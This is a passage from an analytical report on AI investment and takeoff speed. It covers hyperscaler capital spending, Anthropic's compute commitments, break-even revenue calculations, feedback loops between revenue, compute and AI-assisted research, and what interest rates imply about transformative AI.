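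Third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year before. Finance.ua, a Ukrainian site relaying a Financial Times report, puts the quarter's total at $207 billion instead of $210 billion. The difference seems to come from Amazon's finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases on credit.

Spending guidance for 2026 rose by about $90 billion between January and July and has hardly changed since. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by the same amount because suppliers were late with data-centre capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) confirms that Microsoft's $170 billion figure is for calendar 2026, although some reports assign it to the company's 2027 financial year.

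None of the four has published a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Wachter and Wachter estimate $985 billion, or $1.09 trillion including Oracle. Bank of America's estimate goes as high as $1.163 trillion, according to the Italian site LaC News24. These forecasts draw largely on the same hints from the same few companies, so they don't confirm one another.

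### Cash flow and borrowing

Three of the four companies now have negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeds the cash their operations generate. According to Finance.ua, free cash flow in the third quarter was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft's was plus $18.6 billion. A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined surplus of $36.4 billion. Data centres don't account for the whole change, because Alphabet also paid a European Commission fine and built up inventory for sales of its own AI chips.

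Amazon's deficit came from heavier spending, not from a weaker business. Its operations generated $168.3 billion in cash over twelve months, up 29%, according to its third-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). But its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. Amazon reported that summer that it was minus $7.6 billion for the year to June 2026, and it fell to minus $42.4 billion for the year to September.

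Companies can cover such deficits from savings for a while, but they are also borrowing heavily. The four hyperscalers and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and that Meta plans to sell $95 billion with support from chip makers. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers' combined cash flow to be about minus $163 billion in 2027.

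Heavy borrowing gives outside investors more influence over how much companies build, but it is weaker evidence of what those investors think about AI. Alphabet, for example, could repay its bonds from search advertising even if its data centres failed.

### Dollars and computing power

Capital spending can rise without a matching rise in AI computing power, and some of it is not for AI. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that about 75% of the largest cloud companies' 2026 spending goes on AI infrastructure. Amazon's spending also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion total in the third quarter.

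Leasing has the opposite effect, because it keeps part of the build-out out of reported capex. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the US Federal Reserve warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that capex could increasingly understate AI investment as hyperscalers lease more of their data centres. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Meta owns only 20% of two data-centre projects that will cost $41 billion, and will start renting them in 2028 and 2029.

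The total for the four hyperscalers also omits other builders. Wachter and Wachter count $38 billion of 2025 capex at the AI developer xAI and four "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, which would make it one of the world's largest buyers.

Price changes also make it harder to infer computing capacity from spending. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects capex to grow faster in the first half of 2027 partly because memory and storage cost more, according to udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a Taiwanese news report. If memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost and its price doubles, the same server costs 20% more and computes no faster. But Soto and colleagues show that the cost of AI chips per unit of computing has fallen steeply over several years.

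A shift towards short-lived equipment can make computing power grow faster than total spending. About 75% of Microsoft's third-quarter capital spending went on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. Its total capital spending rose by about 30%, but its spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled, from roughly $17 billion to $34 billion. The growth in total spending therefore understates how much more computing equipment Microsoft bought.

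Such equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete sooner. Brightman (2026), in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable*, argues that more than half of 2026 capex replaces obsolete hardware. That estimate seems high. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year, and by their figures the five companies had about $900 billion of it at the end of 2025. Replacing a quarter of that would cost $225 billion, or 30% of planned 2026 spending. Hardware would have to lose value much faster for replacement to account for half of spending.

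Late deliveries can make capital spending fall short of forecasts even when demand is strong. Microsoft expected to spend $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion because outside suppliers of computing capacity were behind schedule. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said demand still exceeded supply. The shortfall therefore did not reflect a loss of confidence in AI.

### Comparison with telecoms and railways

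Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capex at 0.8% of US GDP in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025, and they expect it to reach 2.4% in 2026. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, so the AI boom appears to have far exceeded that peak.

If only 75% of the 2026 spending is for AI, the share falls to 1.8% of US GDP, which narrows the margin. The companies also build outside the United States. If a quarter of the AI spending went abroad, the domestic share would be about 1.3%, slightly below the telecoms peak. Including the neoclouds and SpaceX would raise the share again. The two booms are probably similar in size relative to the economy, and the AI boom is still growing.

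Railway building is harder to compare this way, because nineteenth-century governments did not compile national accounts and later estimates are uncertain. Wachter and Wachter nevertheless consider it the closest historical parallel. By their figures, US output per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, or only about 1.7% a year. Railways changed where people lived and what they could buy, but the gains took decades to arrive. So an investment boom can be rational, and the technology behind it very important, without growth suddenly accelerating.

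AI assets age faster than those of both earlier booms. Railway lines and fibre-optic cables can carry traffic for decades, so their builders could hope to profit even if customers arrived late. Most AI chips have to earn back their cost within about five years. Spending in 2026 is therefore evidence about what companies expect between now and the early 2030s, but not much evidence about what they expect for 2040.

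### What the spending has to earn

A break-even calculation gives the revenue that would justify a year's capex. If a company spends an amount *I* on assets that last *n* years and wants a yearly return *r*, it needs the same sum *A* each year:

A = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The midpoint of the 2026 guidance is $730 billion. With a five-year life and a 10% return, *A* is about $193 billion a year. The companies must have that much left after paying for electricity, staff and other operating costs. If those costs are 40% of sales, the margin before depreciation is 60% and the required revenue is about $321 billion a year.

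The next table varies the assumptions, again in billions of dollars a year.

| Life of the assets | Needed after operating costs | Revenue at a 40% margin | Revenue at a 60% margin | Revenue at a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 294 | 734 | 489 | 391 |
| 4 years | 230 | 576 | 384 | 307 |
| 5 years | 193 | 481 | 321 | 257 |
| 6 years | 168 | 419 | 279 | 223 |

Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years, while Wachter and Wachter assume four. At a 60% margin, using four years instead of six raises the required revenue by about $105 billion a year. Buildings, which last longer than chips, made up about 35% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure. If the same share of the $730 billion lasted 20 years and the rest lasted five, the required revenue would fall from $321 billion to about $259 billion a year. If everything lasted five years but the required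 return were 15% instead of 10%, it would rise from $321 billion to $363 billion.

A margin of 60% is plausible for a cloud business. AWS kept 39% of its third-quarter sales as operating profit after depreciation, so its margin before depreciation must have been considerably higher. AI services could be less profitable if developers and cloud companies compete on price.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $108 billion a year is only a third of $321 billion. Hyperscalers receive part of that revenue as payment for computing, but they also sell other cloud services and use AI in their own products, so the comparison is loose.

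Amazon's figures allow a better test. About 65% of its third-quarter capex was for AWS, and the same share of its $220 billion capex for 2026 would be $143 billion. By the formula above, justifying that spending would take about $63 billion of yearly revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS sales to grow by over 40% in 2027, which would add at least $74 billion to the current annual rate of $184 billion. So AWS could roughly justify its 2026 spending by growing at close to its current rate, although some of the new equipment will only replace old equipment.

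Each later year of capex adds to the revenue required. By the same method, capex of $376 billion in 2025, $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027 would together require about $925 billion of annual revenue by 2028. William Gildea and Azeem Azhar make a similar estimate, summarised on the investor Edward Conard's website. In their high-investment case, AI infrastructure needs about $1.3 trillion of revenue in 2030, 7.4 times the current level, to earn a 15% return.

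Although these sums are huge for an industry, they are modest by the standards of a takeoff. The 2026 spending could break even on about 3% of Davidson's $10 trillion threshold for the start of takeoff, and all three years' spending could break even on about 9%. Companies can therefore justify the current build-out without expecting AI to do most cognitive work.

### Why companies might spend this much

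Demand for cloud services explains much of the spending. In the third quarter AWS sales rose 39% from a year earlier, Microsoft's Azure grew 48% and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled. Fitzgerald, who also tracks the companies' mentions of superintelligence, counted none by Amazon or Google. Their executives may privately expect it, but they defend the spending to shareholders with ordinary sales forecasts.

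Some of this demand depends on investors' enthusiasm. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, for example. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on commitments to supply Anthropic and OpenAI with seven gigawatts of computing capacity. If investors stopped funding AI developers, cloud providers would lose sales even if the models kept improving.

According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), cloud companies' capex is also partly defensive, because a company that doesn't build may lose customers to those that do. A company may therefore invest even when it expects a poor return. Wachter and Wachter add that several companies may each build as though they will win most of the market, and so build too much in total.

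The spending could also be a bubble. In April, Storm (2026) argued in *Russell's Teapot* that the boom was near its peak, citing cash shortages at AI firms, a looming price war, trouble in private credit and rising energy and interest costs. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since then, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand. But even if demand keeps growing, revenue might not cover the cost of the data centres.

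Wachter and Wachter try to calculate what belief would make the spending rational. In their model, companies build until one more data centre would earn only its cost of capital, and the amount of capital they want rises in proportion to productivity in their AI business. They estimate that the five companies had $620 billion of such capital in 2022. Investment from 2024 to 2027, including their own estimate for 2027, comes to $2,452 billion. Part of this replaces worn-out equipment at 25% a year, and the rest enlarges the stock:

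productivity multiple = (2,452 / 620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

The spending thus makes sense if AI has raised productivity in that business to about 2.7 times its earlier level. If the companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, the multiple would be about 2.4. Wachter and Wachter also considered the case where every company expects to be the only survivor, and found that the required multiple ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. So even if the companies are overconfident about market share, the spending still requires a large productivity gain.

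In the model, the 2.7-fold gain adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year. The paper's scenarios in which GDP rises by 20% or 58% assume one or two further productivity jumps. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% yearly chance of those jumps to represent maximum uncertainty, rather than inferring it from capital spending. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* considers the 5% case the most useful for decisions, but warns that the estimate is too high if companies are overbuilding.

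Even taken at face value, the investment data point to an economic effect that would fit either a gradual takeoff or the early stages of a fast one. A company that expected superintelligent AI in 2029 would buy chips in 2026, but so would a company that only expected its cloud sales to keep growing by 40% a year. The data are therefore probably about equally likely under either kind of takeoff.

### How much a believer in full automation would spend

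The spending may be more informative because it is so small. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment and automation affect each other. In the model, investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. An imaginary planner who knows how the technology will develop chooses the investment that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time.

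*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone, or 24% of world output. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would allow AI to produce much of the value those wages now buy. As a rough illustration, if automation were worth half that wage bill each year, spending $25 trillion to get it one year sooner would break even.

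The hyperscalers spent $376 billion in 2025, about 1.5% of GATE's figure. The $730 billion they plan to spend in 2026 is still about 3% of it, even with their non-AI spending included. Potlogea and Ho also ran a more cautious version, in which developers capture less of the benefit of their research and AI has a 50% chance of never automating more than 30% of tasks. In that version, investment fell to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion, which is still about 40 times what the hyperscalers spent in 2025.

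Potlogea and Ho are more inclined to think that the world is investing too little than that companies don't believe full automation is near, though they admit that they can't identify the main cause of the gap. There are several reasons not to use the gap to measure what companies believe.

Unlike the planner, which counts every benefit to consumers, a company counts only its own profit. If competition drove prices down to cost, AI could be worth trillions to its users but earn little for whoever paid for the data centres. Potlogea and Ho doubt that uncaptured benefits explain the whole gap, because in GATE, reducing the developers' share of the gains from research barely changed investment in 2025. But GATE has no competing firms, so it can't show how a price war would affect companies' willingness to invest.

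Companies could not have spent $25 trillion even if they had wanted to. All private fixed investment in the United States, from houses to factories, is about $5.5 trillion a year. GATE makes very rapid expansion costly, but evidently not costly enough to reflect how slowly chips and power stations get built. Companies would also have to raise the money from investors who might not share their beliefs.

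Other obstacles would hold back even a company confident about the technology. Potlogea and Ho mention future regulation, heavy taxes on AI profits and the unknown cost of robots for physical work. They add that investors may dislike unfamiliar risks or follow the crowd, in which case low spending would reflect habit more than a considered forecast.

The GATE model may be wrong. Its same default simulation has world output growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. If its growth forecast is that far off, its investment figure is a poor guide to what a sensible believer in full automation would spend. GATE also leaves out the kind of software-led takeoff people usually describe, so we can't tell from the gap whether companies expect one.

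Still, the gap is large enough to count against the idea that companies and their investors are nearly certain of full automation within a few years and of large profits from it. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff speed. Most chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete by 2035, so an executive who expects a fast takeoff that year has little more reason to buy them than one who expects a gradual takeoff.

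## How revenue and investment could speed up capability growth

Better AI models earn more revenue and attract more investment. Developers spend much of that money on computing power, which they use to build even better models. This investment loop could accelerate capability growth even if AI contributed nothing to research. Whether it does depends on how strongly each step drives the next and how long each cycle takes.

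### From better models to more money

Lifland and colleagues fitted a curve in which revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The leading developer's revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2026 fits a weaker relationship, in which it rises tenfold for about every 21 points.

Developers can also spend money they have not yet earned. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers get more of their budgets from investors, based on those investors' expectations, than from current revenue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. That is nearly four times its total revenue since the start of 2023. Anthropic expected another $84.6 billion after fees from its stock market listing and a private share sale, according to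 Observer.

Outside investment speeds up the loop because companies can spend it before the sales come in. It also makes the loop depend on what investors believe. Investors impressed by a demonstration could fund a data centre before anyone has bought the product, and a market crash could stop construction while the models are still improving.

### From money to computing power

Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025 and had about $4.6 billion in revenue. Investors therefore paid for much of its computing power. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 1.8 times its computing bill of $8.9 billion.

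Most of that bill went to building better models. Serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion, while training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude cost at least $5.9 billion, about five times as much as a year earlier, according to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The split matters because chips serving customers bring in money but do not train the next model.

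Anthropic's costs are about to rise. Its contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, which is 87% of its revenue run rate at the end of October 2026. Revenue at that level probably would not cover these payments after Anthropic paid its resellers and staff, so it needs either more growth or outside money to meet its commitments.

Some of the outside money comes from Anthropic's suppliers. Amazon has agreed to lend it up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, according to Mint's *Explained*. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, relaying a Fortune report, describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company. The new company will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. If Anthropic fails to pay,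 Broadcom could have to cover up to about $43 billion in losses.

Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in convertible notes towards the lease payments. Anthropic pays 9% interest on the notes, but the rate rises to 13% if its revenue misses agreed targets. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. The loop can therefore also slow capability growth, because weak sales raise the cost of capital and leave less money for chips.

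### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's computing contracts range from $441 billion to about $900 billion. They differ largely because Anthropic blacked out the overall figure in its first public filing, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains. Journalists added up the individual contracts themselves and made different choices about what to include.

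CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes the confidential draft that gave the earliest total. That total consists of $161.2 billion for Broadcom equipment, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts make up 80% of the total, and Anthropic must pay for nearly all of that share whether or not it uses the capacity.

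Later totals include more contracts. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* also counts capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031, and reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic published its own total on 2 November and raised it slightly eight days later. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* gives the 2 November total as $895.4 billion.

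| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $441 billion | The 70% of seven contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel, according to Tully |
| $518 billion | Contracts with six partners in the confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | Agreements worth $417 billion, plus $125–150 billion of reserved capacity |
| $630 billion | All of the seven contracts that Tully counts |
| About $800 billion | Sums by Tom's Hardware and by MarketWatch, which also counts spending that may never happen |
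| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total on 2 November for all purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | The same total on 10 November |

Anthropic's own total of its commitments is the most complete, but AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions not yet met or comes from contracts that allow termination. That leaves roughly $682 billion of firmer commitments.

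The SpaceX deal is a much smaller commitment than its total price suggests. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), gives a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the agreements signed in May 2026. Three years at that price would cost $45 billion, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's firm obligation at any time is under $4 billion. SpaceX could also take the chips back with the same notice.

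The timing of spending matters more to the loop than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of the commitments falls before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. The other half runs to 2045 and has little bearing on a takeoff that begins this decade.

### From computing power to capability

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points each time its training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Doubling compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, and increasing it tenfold adds about 15.

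Better algorithms also raise effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If training runs grow at the same rate as capacity, effective compute rises about tenfold a year, which matches the ECI's pace of about 15 points a year. On these estimates, slightly more than half of the progress comes from spending on chips.

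### Loop gain

An elasticity is the percentage rise in one quantity that follows from a 1% rise in another. Multiplying the elasticities of all the links in a feedback loop gives the loop gain, the share of an initial percentage rise that returns after one pass around the loop.

Suppose 10% more computing power improves a developer's models enough to raise revenue by 7.5%, and this extra revenue pays for 6% more computing power. The loop gain is 0.6. The next trip adds 3.6%, the one after it 2.2%, and so on. If the gain *g* is below 1, these additions shrink towards zero, and for small changes their sum is

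total rise = initial rise / (1 − g)

With a gain of 0.6, the initial 10% becomes 25%, or 2.5 times as much. With a gain of 0.9, it would become ten times as much, so the result is very sensitive to the gain when the gain is near 1. At exactly 1, each trip adds as much as the last and the rise continues indefinitely, and above 1, each trip adds more than the last.

The same formula applies to growth that continues year after year. If outside inputs alone would make computing power grow at a continuous rate of 20% a year, a loop with a gain of 0.6 would eventually raise that rate to 20% / (1 − 0.6), or 50%. A loop can therefore make progress much faster without making it self-sustaining.

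The investment loop's gain can be roughly estimated from the figures above. Ten times as much computing power adds 15 ECI points, which corresponds to ten times as much revenue on the fitted curve. If training spending rises in proportion to revenue, the gain is about 1. Under the weaker relationship, in which ten times as much revenue takes 21 points, 15 points multiply revenue by only 5.2, and the gain is about 0.7.

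Both estimates are probably too high. Revenue also grew because businesses learned to use AI and developers hired sales staff, so some of the growth would have happened even if the models had not improved. If better models caused only half of the growth (in logarithmic terms), the gain would be between 0.36 and 0.5. The gain must also fall eventually, because revenue cannot keep growing tenfold a year.

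### When AI speeds up AI research

AI also helps its developers find better algorithms, and this feedback needs no extra revenue. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, studied when this feedback would become strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

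In the simplest model, only people improve algorithms, and each discovery can make the next one easier or harder. Progress accelerates if making algorithms 1% better raises the amount they improve each year by more than 1%. Studies of software and many other industries find a much weaker effect, because ideas become harder to find.

The next model adds what they call the core loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI improves algorithms faster. The condition becomes

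a + b × c > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on further discoveries, *b* is the percentage by which 1% more capability raises the yearly improvement in algorithms, and *c* is the percentage by which 1% better algorithms raise capability. Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient.

A shortage of human judgement or of chips for experiments could weaken the core loop over time. AI might also help with only some kinds of improvement, in which case progress would come in a spurt and then stop at the parts AI could not improve. For example, if the code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double the code's speed.

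Cunningham and colleagues also model a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at optimising algorithms but not at most paid work. Company revenue and national output might show little sign of it.

Their fullest model accounts for money by adding together the effects of the core loop, the training compute and data that extra output pays for, and the extra computing power that goes into research. "Output" can mean a country's GDP or a single developer's revenue. If the sum exceeds 1, acceleration sustains itself. They quantify only the core loop, partly for simplicity and partly because the larger economic loops are slower.

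The calculation multiplies three quantities: the return to research, the ECI points gained from each *e*-fold improvement in algorithms, and the proportional increase in research effort from each additional ECI point. It uses 1 for the first, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and 6.5 for the second. Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

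To estimate the actual effect, they compare two Claude models that are 16 ECI points apart. In February 2025, at the time of the earlier model, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speed-up. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop gain of 0.56. The core loop would therefore amplify other progress about 2.3 times but would not sustain itself.

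| Assumption | Gain of the core loop |
|---|---|
| Fourfold speed-up, algorithms improve 3x a year | 0.56 |
| Twofold speed-up, algorithms improve 3x a year | 0.28 |
| Fourfold speed-up, algorithms improve 10x a year | 1.18 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's higher estimate of algorithmic progress, which Cunningham and colleagues cite but don't use in their calculation. If that estimate is right, and research effort has still only tripled each year, the loop is already above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate. Engineers' time is also only one input to research, so making engineers four times faster raises total research effort by less than fourfold.

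An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the speed-up rose from twofold to fourfold during the last 4.5 of those points, the gain over that stretch was about 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be increasing, and cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute running AI coders grew 100-fold in six months.

Their finding that feedback is not yet strong enough therefore applies only to the core loop. The investment loop has a rough gain of between 0.36 and 1, and adding it brings the total to between about 0.9 and 1.6. Nobody has estimated these links well enough to know whether the true total is above 1. Even if it is, much of the feedback depends on construction, which would slow it down.

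### Rising investment in Davidson's model

In Davidson's model, investment responds to what AI can do. His *Takeoff speeds report* expects governments and large companies to "wake up" to AI's potential to add tens of trillions of dollars a year to output. He expects the world to then expand AI computing about as fast as it physically can. He thinks this wake-up will very likely happen before AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, which is where his measure of takeoff starts.

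The largest training run can then grow if the world makes more chips or if a developer uses a larger share of them. Davidson guesses that the number of chips would grow about 1.25-fold a year. He bases this on the recent growth of the chip maker TSMC, on how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War, and on the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. The share going to the largest run could grow faster, about 2.1-fold a year, until it reaches perhaps a tenth of the world's computing.

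Davidson's central guess is that AI that can do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that can do a fifth of them. In the older projections he starts from, spending, chip performance and algorithms each grow by about a third a year, and crossing that gap would take 11 years. With the investment surge, effective compute at first grows about 4.6-fold a year. Crossing the gap would then take about six years if the largest training run can increase its share of the world's chips a hundredfold. If it can increase its share only tenfold, effective compute grows more slowly after three years, and crossing the gap would take about nine years in total.

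These times are based on chips improving at their recent pace and exclude any help from AI. The median of about three years in Davidson's full simulation also includes the effect of AI taking over research tasks.

Using existing chips could produce a very fast takeoff. Davidson imagines a developer buying most of a chip maker's output for a year and training a model with 100 times the computing power of any before it. If the gap is only 100 times, that single purchase could close it. This is possible only if the largest training runs still use a small share of the world's chips. Heavy investment before takeoff therefore makes takeoff start sooner but leaves less room for a sudden jump during it. Davidson estimated that there was room for a jump of at least 1,000 times in 2022, and that this would shrink to between 10 and 100 times by 2030.

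### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought divides the feedback from AI into three loops with different delays. One of these, the software loop, would drive a software-led takeoff. A developer can use some software improvements within days, while others need a new training run that may take about three months.

In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips that existing factories can make. Each design has to pass tests and go through months of manufacturing before anyone can install the chips, so one cycle could take a year or more. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and the machines inside them. At today's construction speed, each cycle takes several years.

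Forethought expects the software loop to take off first and the production loop last, because production requires the most physical work. If AI sped up construction, the later loops would get faster too. The investment loop already includes data-centre construction and will soon depend on new chip factories, even though people still do nearly all the building.

Suppose a better model unexpectedly raises a developer's revenue by 10%, and its investment loop has a gain of 0.8. The developer spends the money on a new data centre, which takes two years to build. Training a model and selling it takes another six months, so each trip around the loop takes two and a half years. The next table shows how much this delay matters by comparing the developer with one that can get chips immediately and completes each trip in six months.

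| Time after the first rise | Total rise with chips available at once | Total rise with two years of construction |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 24% | 10% |
| 2.5 years | 37% | 18% |
| 5 years | 46% | 24% |
| Eventually | 50% | 50% |

The delay greatly affects how quickly the loop progresses but not how far it eventually goes, even if the loop is self-sustaining. With a gain of 1.2, each trip around the loop adds 20% more than the last. The yearly additions would grow by about 44% a year if each trip took six months, but by less than 8% a year if it took two and a half years. The second case would look like a gradual takeoff even though its gain is above 1.

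A new data centre bought with money that developers earn during a takeoff of less than two years would thus open too late to affect it. Only capacity ordered earlier would be ready in time. Developers do order ahead, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. They can also rent chips from others at short notice, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that a quarter of such renting turned Anthropic's operating profit into a loss. Renting also cannot speed up the whole industry, because the chips one developer rents are unavailable to the others.

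### What slows the loop

New data centres need electricity, and connecting them to the grid can take longer than building them. Anthropic warns investors of delays from permits, lawsuits and equipment shortages. It has also reportedly agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, which could reduce its dependence on the grid. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, which is small compared with the $730 billion that the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 alone.

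Memory is also scarce, and its price is rising, so the same spending buys less computing power. Memory makers could expand production, but like other chip makers, they would have to build factories first.

More expensive capital could slow construction even where land and power are available. Rising interest rates have made investors worry that lenders may pull back from smaller cloud companies, according to udn. Higher rates alone would slow a fast-growing business only slightly, since raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds only about 13% to the revenue data centres need. It would be much worse if lenders refused to lend, especially for a developer that has promised to pay for capacity before knowing whether customers will want it.

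The loop gain already includes diminishing returns. Each further 15 ECI points takes ten times as much effective compute as the previous 15. If revenue stops rising tenfold with each 15-point increase, the loop gain falls, however easily developers can borrow.

### If spending stops growing

The rapid growth of computing power depends on spending that cannot keep growing at its present rate. If the hyperscalers' capital spending doubled every year from $730 billion in 2026, it would reach $11.7 trillion in 2030. That is about 10% of today's world output, the point at which spending stops rising in Davidson's model.

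Growth could slow much sooner. The research group Epoch AI has argued that larger data centres take longer to plan and build, so developers have to commit more money further ahead, when they know less about future demand. Investors may then prefer to wait for evidence that the last round of spending paid off.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who also studies AI scaling, points to another reason. Many recent gains came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. When this stage made up 1% of the cost of training, a developer could do ten times as much of it for about 9% more money. Once it makes up half, doing ten times as much multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord also notes that some gains came from letting models work longer on each question, which raises the cost of every answer.

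The figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much capability growth would slow if spending stayed flat. Computing power would eventually grow only because chips improve, by about 28% a year. If algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, the ECI would rise by about 9 points a year instead of 15. But researchers also need chips for experiments, so algorithmic progress might slow too. If it fell to half its present rate, the ECI would rise by only about 5 points a year.

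A spending slowdown would therefore not stop AI progress, but it could delay the point at which AI takes over AI research. A takeoff would then depend largely on whether the core loop's gain had reached 1 by that point. If it had, better algorithms could in principle keep progress accelerating on existing chips.

Even that might not be enough, because some algorithms only help at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 100 units while efficiency rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles, but further algorithmic improvements add nothing until the developer gets more chips. A less restrictive explanation they offer is that researchers may have focused on algorithms for larger training runs because they expected to have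 more chips. Researchers might find algorithms that help at the current scale if their chip supply stopped growing.

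## What interest rates and share prices imply

Figures on AI revenue and planned spending come from a few companies, most of which profit from enthusiasm about AI. Bond and share prices depend on a much larger group of investors, including pension funds and insurers that lend for up to 30 years. If enough of them expected AI to transform the economy within that time, the return they demand on long-term loans should already be higher.

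### Why expected riches or extinction would raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turned this idea into a way of forecasting AI. They look at the real interest rate, which is the return on a loan after inflation. Their argument goes as follows:

1. People prefer steady consumption to a poor year followed by a rich one, because an extra dollar matters more to them when they are poor.
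2. Transformative AI would either make people much richer, with world output growing by 30% a year or more, or kill everyone.
3. People who expect either outcome save less and try to borrow more, since neither the rich nor the dead need savings.
4. Everyone can't borrow at once, so the real interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.
5. Investors use the available information well, so long-term rates contain a good forecast.
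6. Long-term real rates are low, so transformative AI is probably not near.

The first four steps lead to a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

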